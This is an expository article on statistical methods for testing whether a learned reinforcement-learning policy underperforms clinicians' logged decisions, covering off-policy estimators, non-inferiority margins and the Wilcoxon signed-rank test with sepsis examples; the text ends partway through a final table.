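# Statistical tests for whether a learned policy underperforms observed returns in offline evaluation

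## Logged data, policy value and off-policy estimates

Offline evaluation means judging a decision rule from records that a different rule produced. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, call such a rule a policy. A computer can learn a policy from past cases, but trying it on new ones may be dangerous or unethical. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) lists robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy as fields with this problem. Most of the published examples below come from medicine. Before anyone uses a learned policy, analysts can estimate the results it would get, which is much of the difficulty, and then test statistically whether they are worse than the recorded results.

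Septic shock is a collapse of blood pressure that follows a severe infection. Doctors treat it first with norepinephrine, which narrows the blood vessels, and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. No randomised trial has established when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) derived a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule recommends either starting vasopressin or holding off. Clinicians had given vasopressin to 31% of 10,217 patients elsewhere. The rule would have recommended it for 87% of them, typically an hour sooner.

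That is a large change in the care of people who often die (28% to 43% of them in hospital, depending on the dataset), and the team did not try it on anyone. They estimated from records that the rule would beat the clinicians by 31 points (95% confidence interval 15 to 52) on a score that combines survival with measures such as blood pressure and organ failure. Among 628 California patients whom the team kept out of the training data, the estimated difference was 15 points, with an interval from −48 to 129, which includes both a large loss and a large gain. The team wrote that bedside use would need randomised trials.

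*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read such studies, also cautions that the apparent mortality benefit is larger than that found in trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, where the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial of timing, which compares a low and a high norepinephrine-equivalent dose as the trigger for vasopressin. Neither arm follows the learned rule, so the only evidence on the rule itself comes from the logged records.

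### Notation

The records consist of trajectories. A trajectory is one logged sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as one patient's hospital stay:

$$\tau = (s_1, a_1, r_1, \dots, s_T, a_T, r_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, a summary of the patient at step $t$; $a_t$ is the action the clinician took; and $r_t$ is the reward, a number that scores what followed. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) divided the stays of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis into four-hour steps. They sorted intravenous fluids and vasopressors into five dose levels each, giving 25 possible actions. The reward was zero until the last step, when it was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The AI Clinician, the best-known policy of this kind, also chooses doses of fluids and vasopressors (Komorowski,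 Celi and colleagues, *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*).

The observed return of trajectory $i$ is the sum of its rewards,

$$G_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The behaviour policy $\pi_b$ is the rule that produced the data, and $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it leads to action $a$ in state $s$. For hospital records it describes what the clinicians did, with all their variation. The learned policy is $\pi$. The value of a policy, $V(\pi)$ or $V(\pi_b)$, is the expected return if that policy made the decisions. The learned policy underperforms when the difference $\Delta = V(\pi) - V(\pi_b)$ lies below zero.

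Estimating $V(\pi_b)$ takes no special method. The clinicians' decisions produced the $n$ returns in the records, so the plain average will do:

$$\hat V(\pi_b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G_i$$

Gottesman and colleagues used data in which 21% of patients died and stays averaged 13 steps, and they set $\gamma$ to 0.95. A rough calculation gives $0.95^{13} \times (79 - 21) \approx 30$, which agreed with the value they estimated from the data for the physicians' policy.

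There is no average of observed returns for $V(\pi)$, because no patient was treated according to $\pi$. Tang and Wiens (2021) explain in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that observed returns cannot be used to evaluate a learned policy directly, because the policy may lead to a different action from the logged one in the same state. The records don't show what would have followed that other action, so analysts have to infer it using methods called off-policy evaluation.

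### Reweighting the observed returns

Importance sampling keeps the observed returns and changes how much each one counts. A patient whose treatment closely resembles what $\pi$ would have given should count for more. The weight is the probability of the logged actions under $\pi$, divided by their probability under $\pi_b$:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

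The probabilities of the patient's responses to treatment do not appear. They are the same whoever chooses the drugs, so they cancel. The importance sampling (IS) estimate averages the weighted returns, while weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i, \qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{WIS}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i G_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

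This example uses three invented patients, each with two treatment decisions. The return is 1 if the patient lived and 0 if the patient died, without discounting, so a policy's value is its survival rate.

| Patient | Step 1: $\pi / \pi_b$ | Step 2: $\pi / \pi_b$ | Weight $w$ | Return $G$ | $w \times G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 / 0.4 = 2 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
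| C | 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The clinicians' estimated value is 2/3, or about 0.67. Importance sampling estimates the learned policy's value at 3.5/3, or about 1.17, which is impossible for a survival rate. Weighted importance sampling estimates it at 3.5/4, or 0.875.

The impossible figure comes from the high variance of importance sampling, not from an arithmetic error. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true value over many samples, but any single estimate can be far off. On the sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues found that the unweighted estimators varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than the −100 to +100 in which the true value had to lie. A WIS estimate is a weighted average of returns that actually occurred, so it cannot fall outside their range.

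In exchange, WIS has some bias. With only one trajectory, the weight cancels out and the estimate equals that patient's observed return whatever $\pi$ is. The bias fades as the number of trajectories grows, which is why Jiang and Li call the estimator biased but consistent. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) mistakenly claims that WIS is unbiased.

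Patient A has three quarters of the total weight. If A had died, the WIS estimate would have dropped from 0.875 to 0.125, while the clinicians' average would have dropped from 0.67 to 0.33. The effective sample size of the three patients is about 1.7 equally weighted patients.

Nobody knows $\pi_b$ exactly for real data, so analysts estimate it by counting how often clinicians took each action in each state or by training a model to predict the clinicians' choices. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) describes blending 5% of uniformly random choice into that estimate, which keeps every denominator above zero. Many learned policies are also deterministic, meaning they put all the probability on one action, so a single logged action that differs from the policy's choice sets the whole trajectory's weight to zero. Tang and Wiens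 describe the usual remedy of giving the preferred action a probability of, say, 0.99 and sharing the rest among the other actions. The resulting estimate is for this softened policy, which is usually close enough to the original.

Jiang and Li also give a step-by-step version of importance sampling, which weights each reward using only the decisions made up to that point. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, but changes nothing when the only reward comes at the end of a patient's stay, as in the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues.

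### Predicting returns by repeated regression

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) does without these weights. Its object is a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, write the method as a series of regressions, each of which fits a function $f$ to targets built from the previous fit. For a policy that may give several actions some probability, the step is

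$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q_k(s',a') - f(s,a) \Big]^2 ,$$

where the outer sum runs over all logged steps and $s'$ is the state that came next.

Suppose $Q_0$ is zero everywhere and the reward comes only at the end of the stay. The first regression then predicts the immediate reward, so it picks up only how final decisions turned out. In the second, the target for the last-but-one decision is the first regression's prediction for the next state, averaged over the actions that $\pi$ would take there. What the clinician actually did next plays no part in that average, and this is how the method switches from one policy to the other. Each further pass carries the outcome back by one more step. Once the passes cover the length of a stay, the analyst averages the predictions over the patients' first states $s_1^{(i)}$:

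$$\hat V_{\mathrm{FQE}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_1^{(i)})\, Q(s_1^{(i)}, a)$$

Without a long product of ratios, the estimate varies much less from sample to sample, even when $\pi$ differs considerably from clinical practice. But it will be biased if the chosen kind of function cannot represent the true $Q$, and Jiang and Li stress that the size of the bias is hard to determine from the data. Gottesman and colleagues found such bias in a related method, which fits a model of how patients respond and computes a policy's value from the model. That method estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, even though a value of about 50 would already have meant that no patient died.

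Tang and Wiens compared four off-policy methods on a sepsis task and found that FQE was consistently the best at ranking candidate policies, though it required a lot of computation. This is good evidence for using FQE to choose among learned policies, but weaker evidence for using it to compare a learned policy with clinicians. An error that inflates every candidate's estimate equally doesn't change their ranking, but it does bias a comparison with the clinicians' average return, which contains no such error. Zhang and colleagues also ran FQE on the clinicians' policy, which may let part of the error cancel.

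Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches by starting from a fitted prediction and adding an importance-weighted correction for the gap between that prediction and the logged outcomes. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) used one in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They estimated their policy's value at 0.214 above an estimated clinician reference, with an interval from 0.091 to 0.300, and report a consistent result from FQE.

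### What the estimators assume

Such agreement is reassuring about the fitting and the weights, but less so about the data, because all these methods rely on the same assumptions about how the records were generated.

One is support, which requires that if $\pi$ might lead to an action in some kind of state, clinicians sometimes took that action in that kind of state. Without such cases, importance sampling has nothing to reweight, and FQE extrapolates. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, note that importance sampling then underestimates the policy's value, but they scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. With negative returns, it can overestimate the value. Even when support holds, the data may contain few such cases. In the vasopressin study, the rule recommended the drug and clinicians at some point started it for 2,362 patients, but both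 happened in the same hour for only 338 of them (14%).

The estimators also require that there be no unmeasured confounding, meaning that the records include every factor that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Sicker patients get more aggressive treatment and die more often, so if the records miss part of how sick they were, the treatment looks harmful. No statistical check can confirm that the records are complete in this sense, and Gottesman and colleagues leave that judgement to people who know the disease. The vasopressin data, for instance, did not include the source of the infection.

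The state is the analyst's summary of the patient's history. Even when the record is complete, this summary must include everything in the history that affects the choice of treatment and what happens afterward. Whether it can include just the last dose of a drug or needs the total so far is a medical question.

Thomas and colleagues add that future conditions must resemble those in which the data were collected. If a hospital changes its protocols or its mix of patients, any estimate from older records becomes less reliable. The trajectories used to evaluate a policy must also be separate from those used to learn it. Jiang and Li require this for unbiased estimates, and it is why the vasopressin team set aside part of the California data before training.

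### The vocabulary of testing

Even when two policies are equally good, an estimate of $\Delta$ will almost never be exactly zero, because it varies with the set of patients in the data. Hypothesis tests account for this variation. They start from a null hypothesis, such as $\Delta = 0$, and reject it only if the data provide strong enough evidence against it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis were true.

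In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) applied WIS to 6,928 patients not used to train their model. They estimated that its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher than the clinicians' decisions, with an interval from 1.22 to 4.61 and a p-value of 0.003. If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur in about three samples out of a thousand. The p-value is not the probability that the policies are equally good, and it does not account for confounding or any other failure of the assumptions above.

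A two-sided test counts large differences in either direction as evidence against the null hypothesis. A one-sided test counts differences in only one direction, such as estimates that put the learned policy below the clinicians. Before looking at the data, the analyst fixes a level, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. The level is meant to cap how often the test rejects a true null hypothesis (a false rejection), but it does so only to the extent that the test suits the data. Thomas and colleagues warn that Student's t-test, which treats the average as normally distributed, can exceed its stated error rate. Importance-weighted returns often have a long upper tail that makes the normal approximation poor.

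Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. It is higher when the shortfall is larger, and it also depends on the number of trajectories and how widely the returns vary. Sivaraman and colleagues repeated their comparison in the patients whose viable treatments varied most, and the model was an estimated 1.43 points below the clinicians (p = 0.72, interval −4.21 to 1.83). With estimates this imprecise, a test has little power to detect a shortfall of one or two points.

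## Which hypothesis is tested and what a non-significant result means

In a test for underperformance, the null hypothesis is that the learned policy is no worse than the behaviour policy, and the policy fails only if the data provide strong evidence that it is worse. In a non-inferiority test, the null hypothesis is that the learned policy is worse, usually by at least a stated amount, and the policy passes only if the data provide strong evidence against this.

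The music-streaming company Spotify uses both. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe its rules for deciding whether to release a change after a randomised experiment on users. If the aim is to increase music listening, the company wants evidence of an increase. For podcast listening, which might suffer as a result, it wants evidence that any fall is smaller than a fixed tolerance. It also tests both measures for deterioration, presuming that neither has got worse. Applied to $\Delta$, the learned policy's value minus the behaviour policy's, the three tests look like this:

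| Test | Null hypothesis | The policy passes if the analyst | Error that the level caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underperformance | $\Delta \ge 0$ | does not reject the null | failing a policy that is no worse |
| Superiority | $\Delta \le 0$ | rejects the null | passing a policy that is no better |
| Non-inferiority, margin $m$ | $\Delta \le -m$ | rejects the null | passing a policy that is worse by $m$ or more |

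When a policy will treat patients, passing a harmful policy is usually the more serious mistake. In a test for underperformance, the test's power, not its significance level, limits the probability of that mistake. When planning sample sizes, Schultzberg and colleagues list an effect size for the superiority and non-inferiority tests but none for the deterioration test.

The next table shows how the chance of passing each test changes as the data shrink, both for a policy whose true value is 0.10 below the clinicians' and for one that is exactly as good. The estimates follow a normal distribution, each test is one-sided at 5%, and the non-inferiority margin is 0.10. Each row has roughly a quarter of the data of the row above.

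| Standard error | Worse policy passes underperformance test | Worse policy passes non-inferiority test | Equally good policy passes non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1% | 5% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.10 | 74% | 5% | 26% |
| 0.20 | 87% | 5% | 13% |

With almost no data, a policy that underperforms would still pass the test for underperformance 95% of the time. A developer could therefore improve the odds of passing by evaluating the policy on fewer patients. Under the non-inferiority test, using fewer patients would make a good policy fail.

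### A worked example

Suppose the return is 1 if a patient survives and 0 otherwise, so that $\Delta$ is a difference in survival rates. An analyst estimates $\Delta$ at −0.02, with a standard error of 0.05. The estimate is 0.4 standard errors below zero, so the one-sided p-value is 0.34 for the null hypothesis $\Delta \ge 0$ and 0.66 for the null hypothesis $\Delta \le 0$. Both are far above 0.05, so the analyst has no good evidence that the policy is either worse or better than the clinicians.

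The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is more informative:

$$-0.02 - 1.645 \times 0.05 \approx -0.10$$

The corresponding upper bound is about +0.06, so the data are compatible with both ten more deaths per hundred patients and six fewer. Describing this result as "no significant difference from clinicians" would be accurate but very misleading.

To test non-inferiority, the analyst checks whether the lower bound lies above $-m$, where the margin $m$ sets how many extra deaths are acceptable. With the same data and estimate, the policy passes at a margin of 0.15 (p = 0.005) but fails at 0.05 (p = 0.27), so the result depends on the margin chosen.

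A policy can be both non-inferior and significantly worse, because "non-inferior" only means "not worse by as much as the margin". If the estimate were −0.04 with a standard error of 0.01, the analyst would reject $\Delta \ge 0$, but the lower bound of about −0.06 would still be above the margin of −0.15. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, includes this case among the possible results of a trial.

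Some non-significant results rule out a serious loss. *Δ-OPE* (Jeunen and Ustimenko, 2024) reports a live experiment with a new recommendation policy on 14.8 million users of a short-video platform. The 95% interval for the relative change in user retention ran from −0.04% to +0.06%, which includes zero but excludes any loss greater than 0.04%. The vasopressin rule's interval among the held-out California patients also includes zero, but the rule would have passed a non-inferiority test there only with a margin of more than 48 points.

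### Who should set the margin

The FDA's guidance for drug trials distinguishes two limits on how much worse a new drug can be than the existing treatment. The larger, M1, is the whole benefit of the existing treatment over a placebo, so a new drug that falls short by M1 may have no effect. The smaller, M2, is the largest clinically acceptable loss, which the FDA treats as a matter of clinical judgement.

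Its example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. In earlier trials, the comparison drug streptokinase had lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1. Reteplase had to keep at least half of that lower bound, so its trial had to rule out mortality 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. The trial did rule this out, and the drug reached the market.

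For a learned policy, someone has to translate such a judgement into units of return. On the ±100 scale of the sepsis data, one more death per hundred patients lowers the average discounted return by about 1 point, and a margin as strict as reteplase's would be about 1.1 points. The vasopressin study's composite score is harder to translate because a loss of 5 points could mean several different things for patients. A clinician would have trouble saying whether such a loss was acceptable.

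In its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the European Medicines Agency asks researchers to base the margin on knowledge of the disease and patients' experiences. It recommends consulting experts or patient representatives, especially where clinical evidence is sparse, and strongly discourages setting or changing the margin after the fact. If a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a relevant loss, the agency wants researchers to admit this instead of picking a margin they can achieve. In the worked example, that rules out choosing a margin of 0.15 to fit the observed lower bound of −0.10.

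In practice, researchers choose margins less rigorously. *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* cites a review by Hersh and colleagues of 67 studies that counted deaths, alone or with other outcomes. Their margins averaged 2.8% and ranged from 0.4% to 19%. Of the trial protocols examined in the article, only one justified its margin on clinical grounds. The rest cited earlier studies with the same margin or gave no reason. In *How do we know a treatment is good enough?*, a survey about non-inferiority trials, respondents most often attributed confidence in a margin, or the lack of it, to whether stakeholders had been involved (13 of 35 coded answers).

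Guidance differs on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests asking how large a shortfall would be acceptable given what the new treatment offers. The FDA allows a larger M2 if the drug has been shown to have an important advantage. The European draft does not accept advantages that researchers merely assume when planning a trial. The European position seems right for learned policies, because their supposed advantages, such as consistency or speed, are often no better supported by evidence than their value is. It also seems unwise to let developers choose the margin alone, since they gain from a wide one. Clinicians who treat the disease and patients who would bear the loss are better placed to choose it.

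Even a well-chosen margin gives little protection against a false finding of non-inferiority if the estimate is biased towards no difference. The FDA warns that careless trials shrink the observed difference between treatments and can produce such a finding. The small-sample bias of weighted importance sampling can have the same effect. With only one trajectory, the estimated difference from the clinicians is zero on average, even for a terrible policy.

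### Mean, median and share made worse

So far $\Delta$ has been a difference in mean return. A test can also address the centre of the paired differences, as the signed-rank test does, or the share of patients whom the policy makes worse off. A policy can look better on one of these three measures and worse on another.

Suppose a policy would raise the return by 1 for nine patients out of ten and lower it by 20 for the tenth. The mean difference is $(9 \times 1 - 20)/10 = -1.1$, so the policy underperforms, although it makes only 10% of patients worse off. The median difference is +1, so an analyst who tested the median could report a benefit. If the policy instead lowered the return by 1 for nine patients and raised it by 20 for the tenth, the mean difference would be +1.1 even though 90% of patients would be worse off.

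The mean difference is the right quantity if the aim is the best total return over many patients and the reward reflects what matters. It is also the easiest to estimate, because it equals the difference between the two policies' mean returns and so doesn't require knowing how the same patient would have fared under both. The median difference and the share of patients made worse off do depend on both outcomes for each patient, and the records contain only one. Tests of individual harm therefore need further assumptions.

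### Fixed and estimated baselines

The standard error in the worked example was for the difference. Analysts sometimes have only the standard error of the learned policy's estimate and treat the clinicians' average as a known number. That is correct if the baseline really is fixed, such as a survival rate that a hospital has set as its minimum. But an average of observed returns would have come out differently with another sample of patients. Jeunen and Ustimenko give the variance of the difference for this case:

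$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V(\pi)\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V(\pi_b)\big) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat V(\pi), \hat V(\pi_b)\big)$$

Suppose the standard errors are 0.05 for the learned policy and 0.03 for the clinicians. If the two estimates come from separate groups of patients, their covariance is zero and the standard error of the difference is about 0.058. Ignoring the uncertainty in the baseline would then make the lower bound too high. If both estimates come from the same patients and have a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is 0.04, which is smaller than the learned policy's 0.05. A sample with many survivors tends to raise both estimates, so part of the sampling error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

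With importance sampling, the estimated difference is the average of $(w_i - 1)G_i$ over the trajectories, and its standard error is calculated from the spread of those terms. If the learned policy always acts as the clinicians do, every weight is 1 and the difference is zero, with no uncertainty. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a related idea to sequences of decisions by estimating how much a policy's visits to each state deviate from those of a reference policy.

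Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for computing an interval for the difference. With standard errors of 0.05 and 0.03, the 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates differ by about 0.16. An interval for the difference would exclude zero at 0.11 with separate patients, or at 0.08 with the correlated estimates. In simulations of recommendation policies, Jeunen and Ustimenko found that estimating the difference directly gave more power than comparing separate intervals. The loss of power matters most in a test for underperformance, because the test then misses more harmful policies.

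### Testing each action against the clinicians' choice

Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, put a hypothesis test inside the learning process. Their method, ESRL, keeps the behaviour policy's action unless there is strong evidence for a different one. In each state $s$ and at each time $t$, the null hypothesis is

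$$H_0:\; Q_t(s, a_{\text{new}}) \le Q_t(s, a_{\text{usual}}),$$

where $a_{\text{usual}}$ is the action clinicians took most often and both sides assume that the ESRL policy makes all later decisions. The paper's introduction words the null the other way round, but the equation and the algorithm place the burden of proof on the new action.

The test is Bayesian and uses a posterior distribution over possible models of the disease and its treatment, based on the records and prior assumptions about how patients respond. The algorithm draws many models from this distribution and works backwards from the last decision. It uses half of the models to select a candidate action by vote and the other half to test that action. The share of test models in which the candidate is no better than the usual action estimates the posterior probability of $H_0$. If that share is below a chosen level $\alpha$,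 the policy adopts the candidate. With 250 models and $\alpha = 0.05$, for example, the candidate must be better in at least 119 of the 125 test models.

ESRL estimates the probability that the null hypothesis is true, given the data, the prior and the form of the model, which a p-value does not measure. If clinicians rarely tried an action, its possible values are spread widely, so many models show no gain from it and the policy keeps the usual choice. In one state of a simulated river, swimming left had the higher estimated mean value, but the estimates were very uncertain. ESRL kept the behaviour policy's action, swimming right, which was optimal.

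Sonabend-W and colleagues also applied the method to 12,991 sepsis records with ten time steps each, grouping patients' conditions into 1,000 states. ESRL hardly departed from what clinicians did, and the researchers concluded that the data did not support doing better than the clinicians. Several methods without such a test had much lower estimated values. But $\alpha$ applies to each state and time separately, so there are up to 10,000 tests here. At $\alpha = 0.05$, up to one in twenty of the adopted changes could be expected to bring no improvement, even if the model is right.

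The paper also has a test for whole policies, whose null hypothesis is that policy 1 has a higher mean value than policy 2. With clinicians as policy 1, a learned policy again passes only if the test rejects the null. However, the formula for the null's probability takes the probability that policy 1 is better in each starting state and averages it over those states. The result is closer to the share of patients for whom policy 1 is better than to the probability that its mean value is higher. Suppose policy 1 is certainly better by 1 point in states where 90% of patients start, and certainly worse by 20 in the rest. The formula gives the null a probability of 0.9, although policy 1's mean value is certainly lower, by 1.1 points. Averaging each sampled model's values over the starting states before comparing the policies would fix this.

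### A gate without a test

Some studies screen policies without a hypothesis test. Hu, Liu and Pei (2026), in *Adaptive training load optimization for sprinters via offline reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to recommend daily training sessions to sprinters, subject to a coach's approval. They kept it for analysis only if three off-policy estimates agreed within 10%, the FQE estimate exceeded the behaviour policy's value, and simulated breaches of safety rules on training load stayed below 5% of athlete-days. The estimates were 0.42 from FQE, 0.39 from a doubly robust method and 0.41 from step-by-step importance sampling, compared with 0.27 for the behaviour policy.

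Hu and colleagues calculated no intervals for these estimates, so the gap of 0.15 could be several standard errors or less than one. The agreement between the three methods adds little evidence, because all three used records from the same athletes and the doubly robust estimate was built on the FQE model. The team acknowledges this and describes the criteria as operational screening, not as "confidence-based evidence of policy superiority or safety".

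If the estimate is unbiased, requiring only that it exceed the baseline amounts to a superiority test at a level of about 50%. A policy exactly as good as the coaches' usual practice would pass about half the time, however many athletes the study included. With a standard error of 0.20, a policy that was 0.10 worse would pass 31% of the time, compared with 5% under the non-inferiority test above and 87% under the test for underperformance.

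The team also re-estimated the policy's value every week and planned to revert to an earlier version if the FQE estimate fell by more than 5%. It fell by 2% to 3% on three occasions, and they kept the policy each time. Without intervals around the estimates, they could not tell whether those falls were noise or the start of a real decline.

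## How the Wilcoxon signed-rank test works

The signed-rank test compares two treatments or policies by their results on the same cases. It ranks the differences by size and checks whether more of the high ranks belong to gains or to losses. Frank Wilcoxon published the test in 1945 in *Individual Comparisons by Ranking Methods* (Wilcoxon, reprinted 1992), where he proposed one ranking method for unpaired results and another for the differences between paired results. Noether's (1992) introduction to the paper called it an "unpretentious little paper". Its two methods soon became central to nonparametric statistics, which does not assume that data follow a particular distribution, such as the normal.

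The signed-rank test is easily confused with the rank-sum test, also known as the Mann-Whitney test, which is for unpaired results. The rank-sum test pools the results of both treatments and ranks them together. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) uses it to compare two ways of training a simulated racing car, with a one-sided p-value of 0.06 for the difference in return. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) treats repeated training runs as unpaired, because the third run of one algorithm has no particular connection with the third run of another. The signed-rank test needs paired results, such as those from two policies that treat the same simulated patient.

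### From differences to a p-value

In this invented example, a learned policy and a baseline policy each treat the same nine simulated patients:

| Patient | Learned | Baseline | Difference | Rank of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 64 | −3 | 4 |
| 2 | 72 | 71 | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 55 | 60 | −5 | 6 |
| 4 | 68 | 70 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 66 | 66 | 0 | none |
| 6 | 50 | 57 | −7 | 8 |
| 7 | 74 | 72 | +2 | 2.5 |
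| 8 | 59 | 65 | −6 | 7 |
| 9 | 63 | 67 | −4 | 5 |

The analyst subtracts the baseline's return from the learned policy's, drops the one difference that is zero, and ranks the other eight by absolute value. Patients 4 and 7 tie for ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5. The ranks of the gains add up to $W^+ = 1 + 2.5 = 3.5$, and those of the losses to $W^- = 32.5$. The two sums always add up to $n(n+1)/2$, which is 36 for eight differences, so either one is enough for the test.

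Under the null hypothesis, each difference was as likely to be a gain as a loss, whatever its size, so all $2^8 = 256$ combinations of the eight signs are equally likely. The one-sided p-value for underperformance is the share of these combinations in which the gains' rank sum is 3.5 or less. Six combinations qualify: no gains at all, a gain only at rank 1, a gain only at either of the two tied ranks, and a gain at rank 1 together with either tied rank. The p-value is 6/256, or about 0.023, so the test finds that the learned policy underperforms at the 5% level. A two-sided test doubles the p-value to 0.047.

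Listing every pattern soon becomes impractical, but a computer can build up the count one rank at a time. Let $c_n(w)$ be the number of ways to choose ranks from 1 to $n$ that add up to $w$. Each choice either leaves out rank $n$ or includes it, so without ties

$$c_n(w) = c_{n-1}(w) + c_{n-1}(w - n).$$

For large samples, analysts use a normal approximation:

$$z = \frac{W^+ - n(n+1)/4}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{24} - \dfrac{\sum_j (t_j^3 - t_j)}{48}}}$$

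The last term corrects for ties, where $t_j$ is the number of differences in the $j$-th tied group. In the example, the expected rank sum is 18 and the variance is $51 - 0.125 = 50.875$, where 0.125 is the correction for the one tied pair. This gives $z = -2.03$ and a p-value of 0.021, close to the exact 0.023 even with only eight differences.

Dropping zeros is simple, but it can strengthen the evidence that the learned policy is better even when the policy does worse on every case. The statistician John Pratt gave the example of thirteen differences: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. Without the zero, the one-sided p-value for improvement is 70/4096, or 0.017. If every difference falls by half a point, the zero becomes a small loss and returns to the ranking, and the p-value drops to 109/8192, or 0.013. Pratt proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences and then leaving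 their ranks out of both sums. For the nine patients above, his method gives a p-value of 7/256, or 0.027.

Zeros and ties are common when the return only records survival. Every difference is then −1, 0 or +1, and all the non-zero differences share the same rank, so the signed-rank test reduces to counting gains and losses.

### What the test assumes and what it estimates

The test assumes that the pairs are independent. If the team entered each of the nine patients twice, the normal approximation would give a p-value of about 0.002 instead of 0.021, even though the duplicates add no information. Less obvious forms of dependence, such as many patients coming from one hospital ward, can also exaggerate the evidence.

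If the null hypothesis is true, the differences must also be symmetric about zero, meaning that a gain of any size is as likely as a loss of the same size. This holds if the two policies are interchangeable, because swapping their labels only reverses the sign of each difference. It may not hold for two different policies with the same mean return, because one might do slightly better on most patients and much worse on a few.

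The Hodges-Lehmann estimate of the centre goes with the test. It is the median of the averages of every possible pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself. The nine differences above give 45 averages, and their median is −2.5. The mean difference is −2.67 and the median difference is −3.

The rank sum $W^+$ is the number of these same averages that are positive, with each zero counted as a half. The eight non-zero differences give 36 averages, of which three are positive and one is exactly zero, so $W^+ = 3.5$. The test in effect checks whether the average of two randomly chosen differences is more often positive or negative. If the differences are symmetric about some centre, that centre is their median and, where a mean exists, their mean. Without symmetry, the mean of the differences, their median and the median of the pairwise averages can differ, even in sign.

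To test for non-inferiority instead, the analyst adds the margin to every difference and then tests for improvement. With a margin of 5 points, the nine differences become 2, 6, 0, 3, 5, −2, 7, −1 and 1, and the p-value is 11/256, or 0.043, so the learned policy passes. But the margin applies to the centre of the differences, so if they are skewed, mean return could still fall short by more than 5 points.

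### The sign test and the t-test on the same data

The sign test counts gains and losses but ignores their sizes. Among the nine patients, there are two gains, both small, and six losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of two or fewer gains out of eight would be 37/256, or 0.145, so the sign test does not reject the null hypothesis.

The paired t-test uses the differences themselves. It divides their mean by its standard error:

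$$t = \frac{\bar D}{s/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{-2.67}{3.16/\sqrt{9}} = -2.53$$

With eight degrees of freedom, the t-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.018, slightly lower than the signed-rank test's. It tests the mean difference, but it requires either normally distributed differences or enough cases for their mean to be close to normal.

The last column below shows what happens if patient 6 has a difference of −70 instead of −7:

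| Test | Uses | p-value for underperformance | p-value with −70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | signs | 0.145 | 0.145 |
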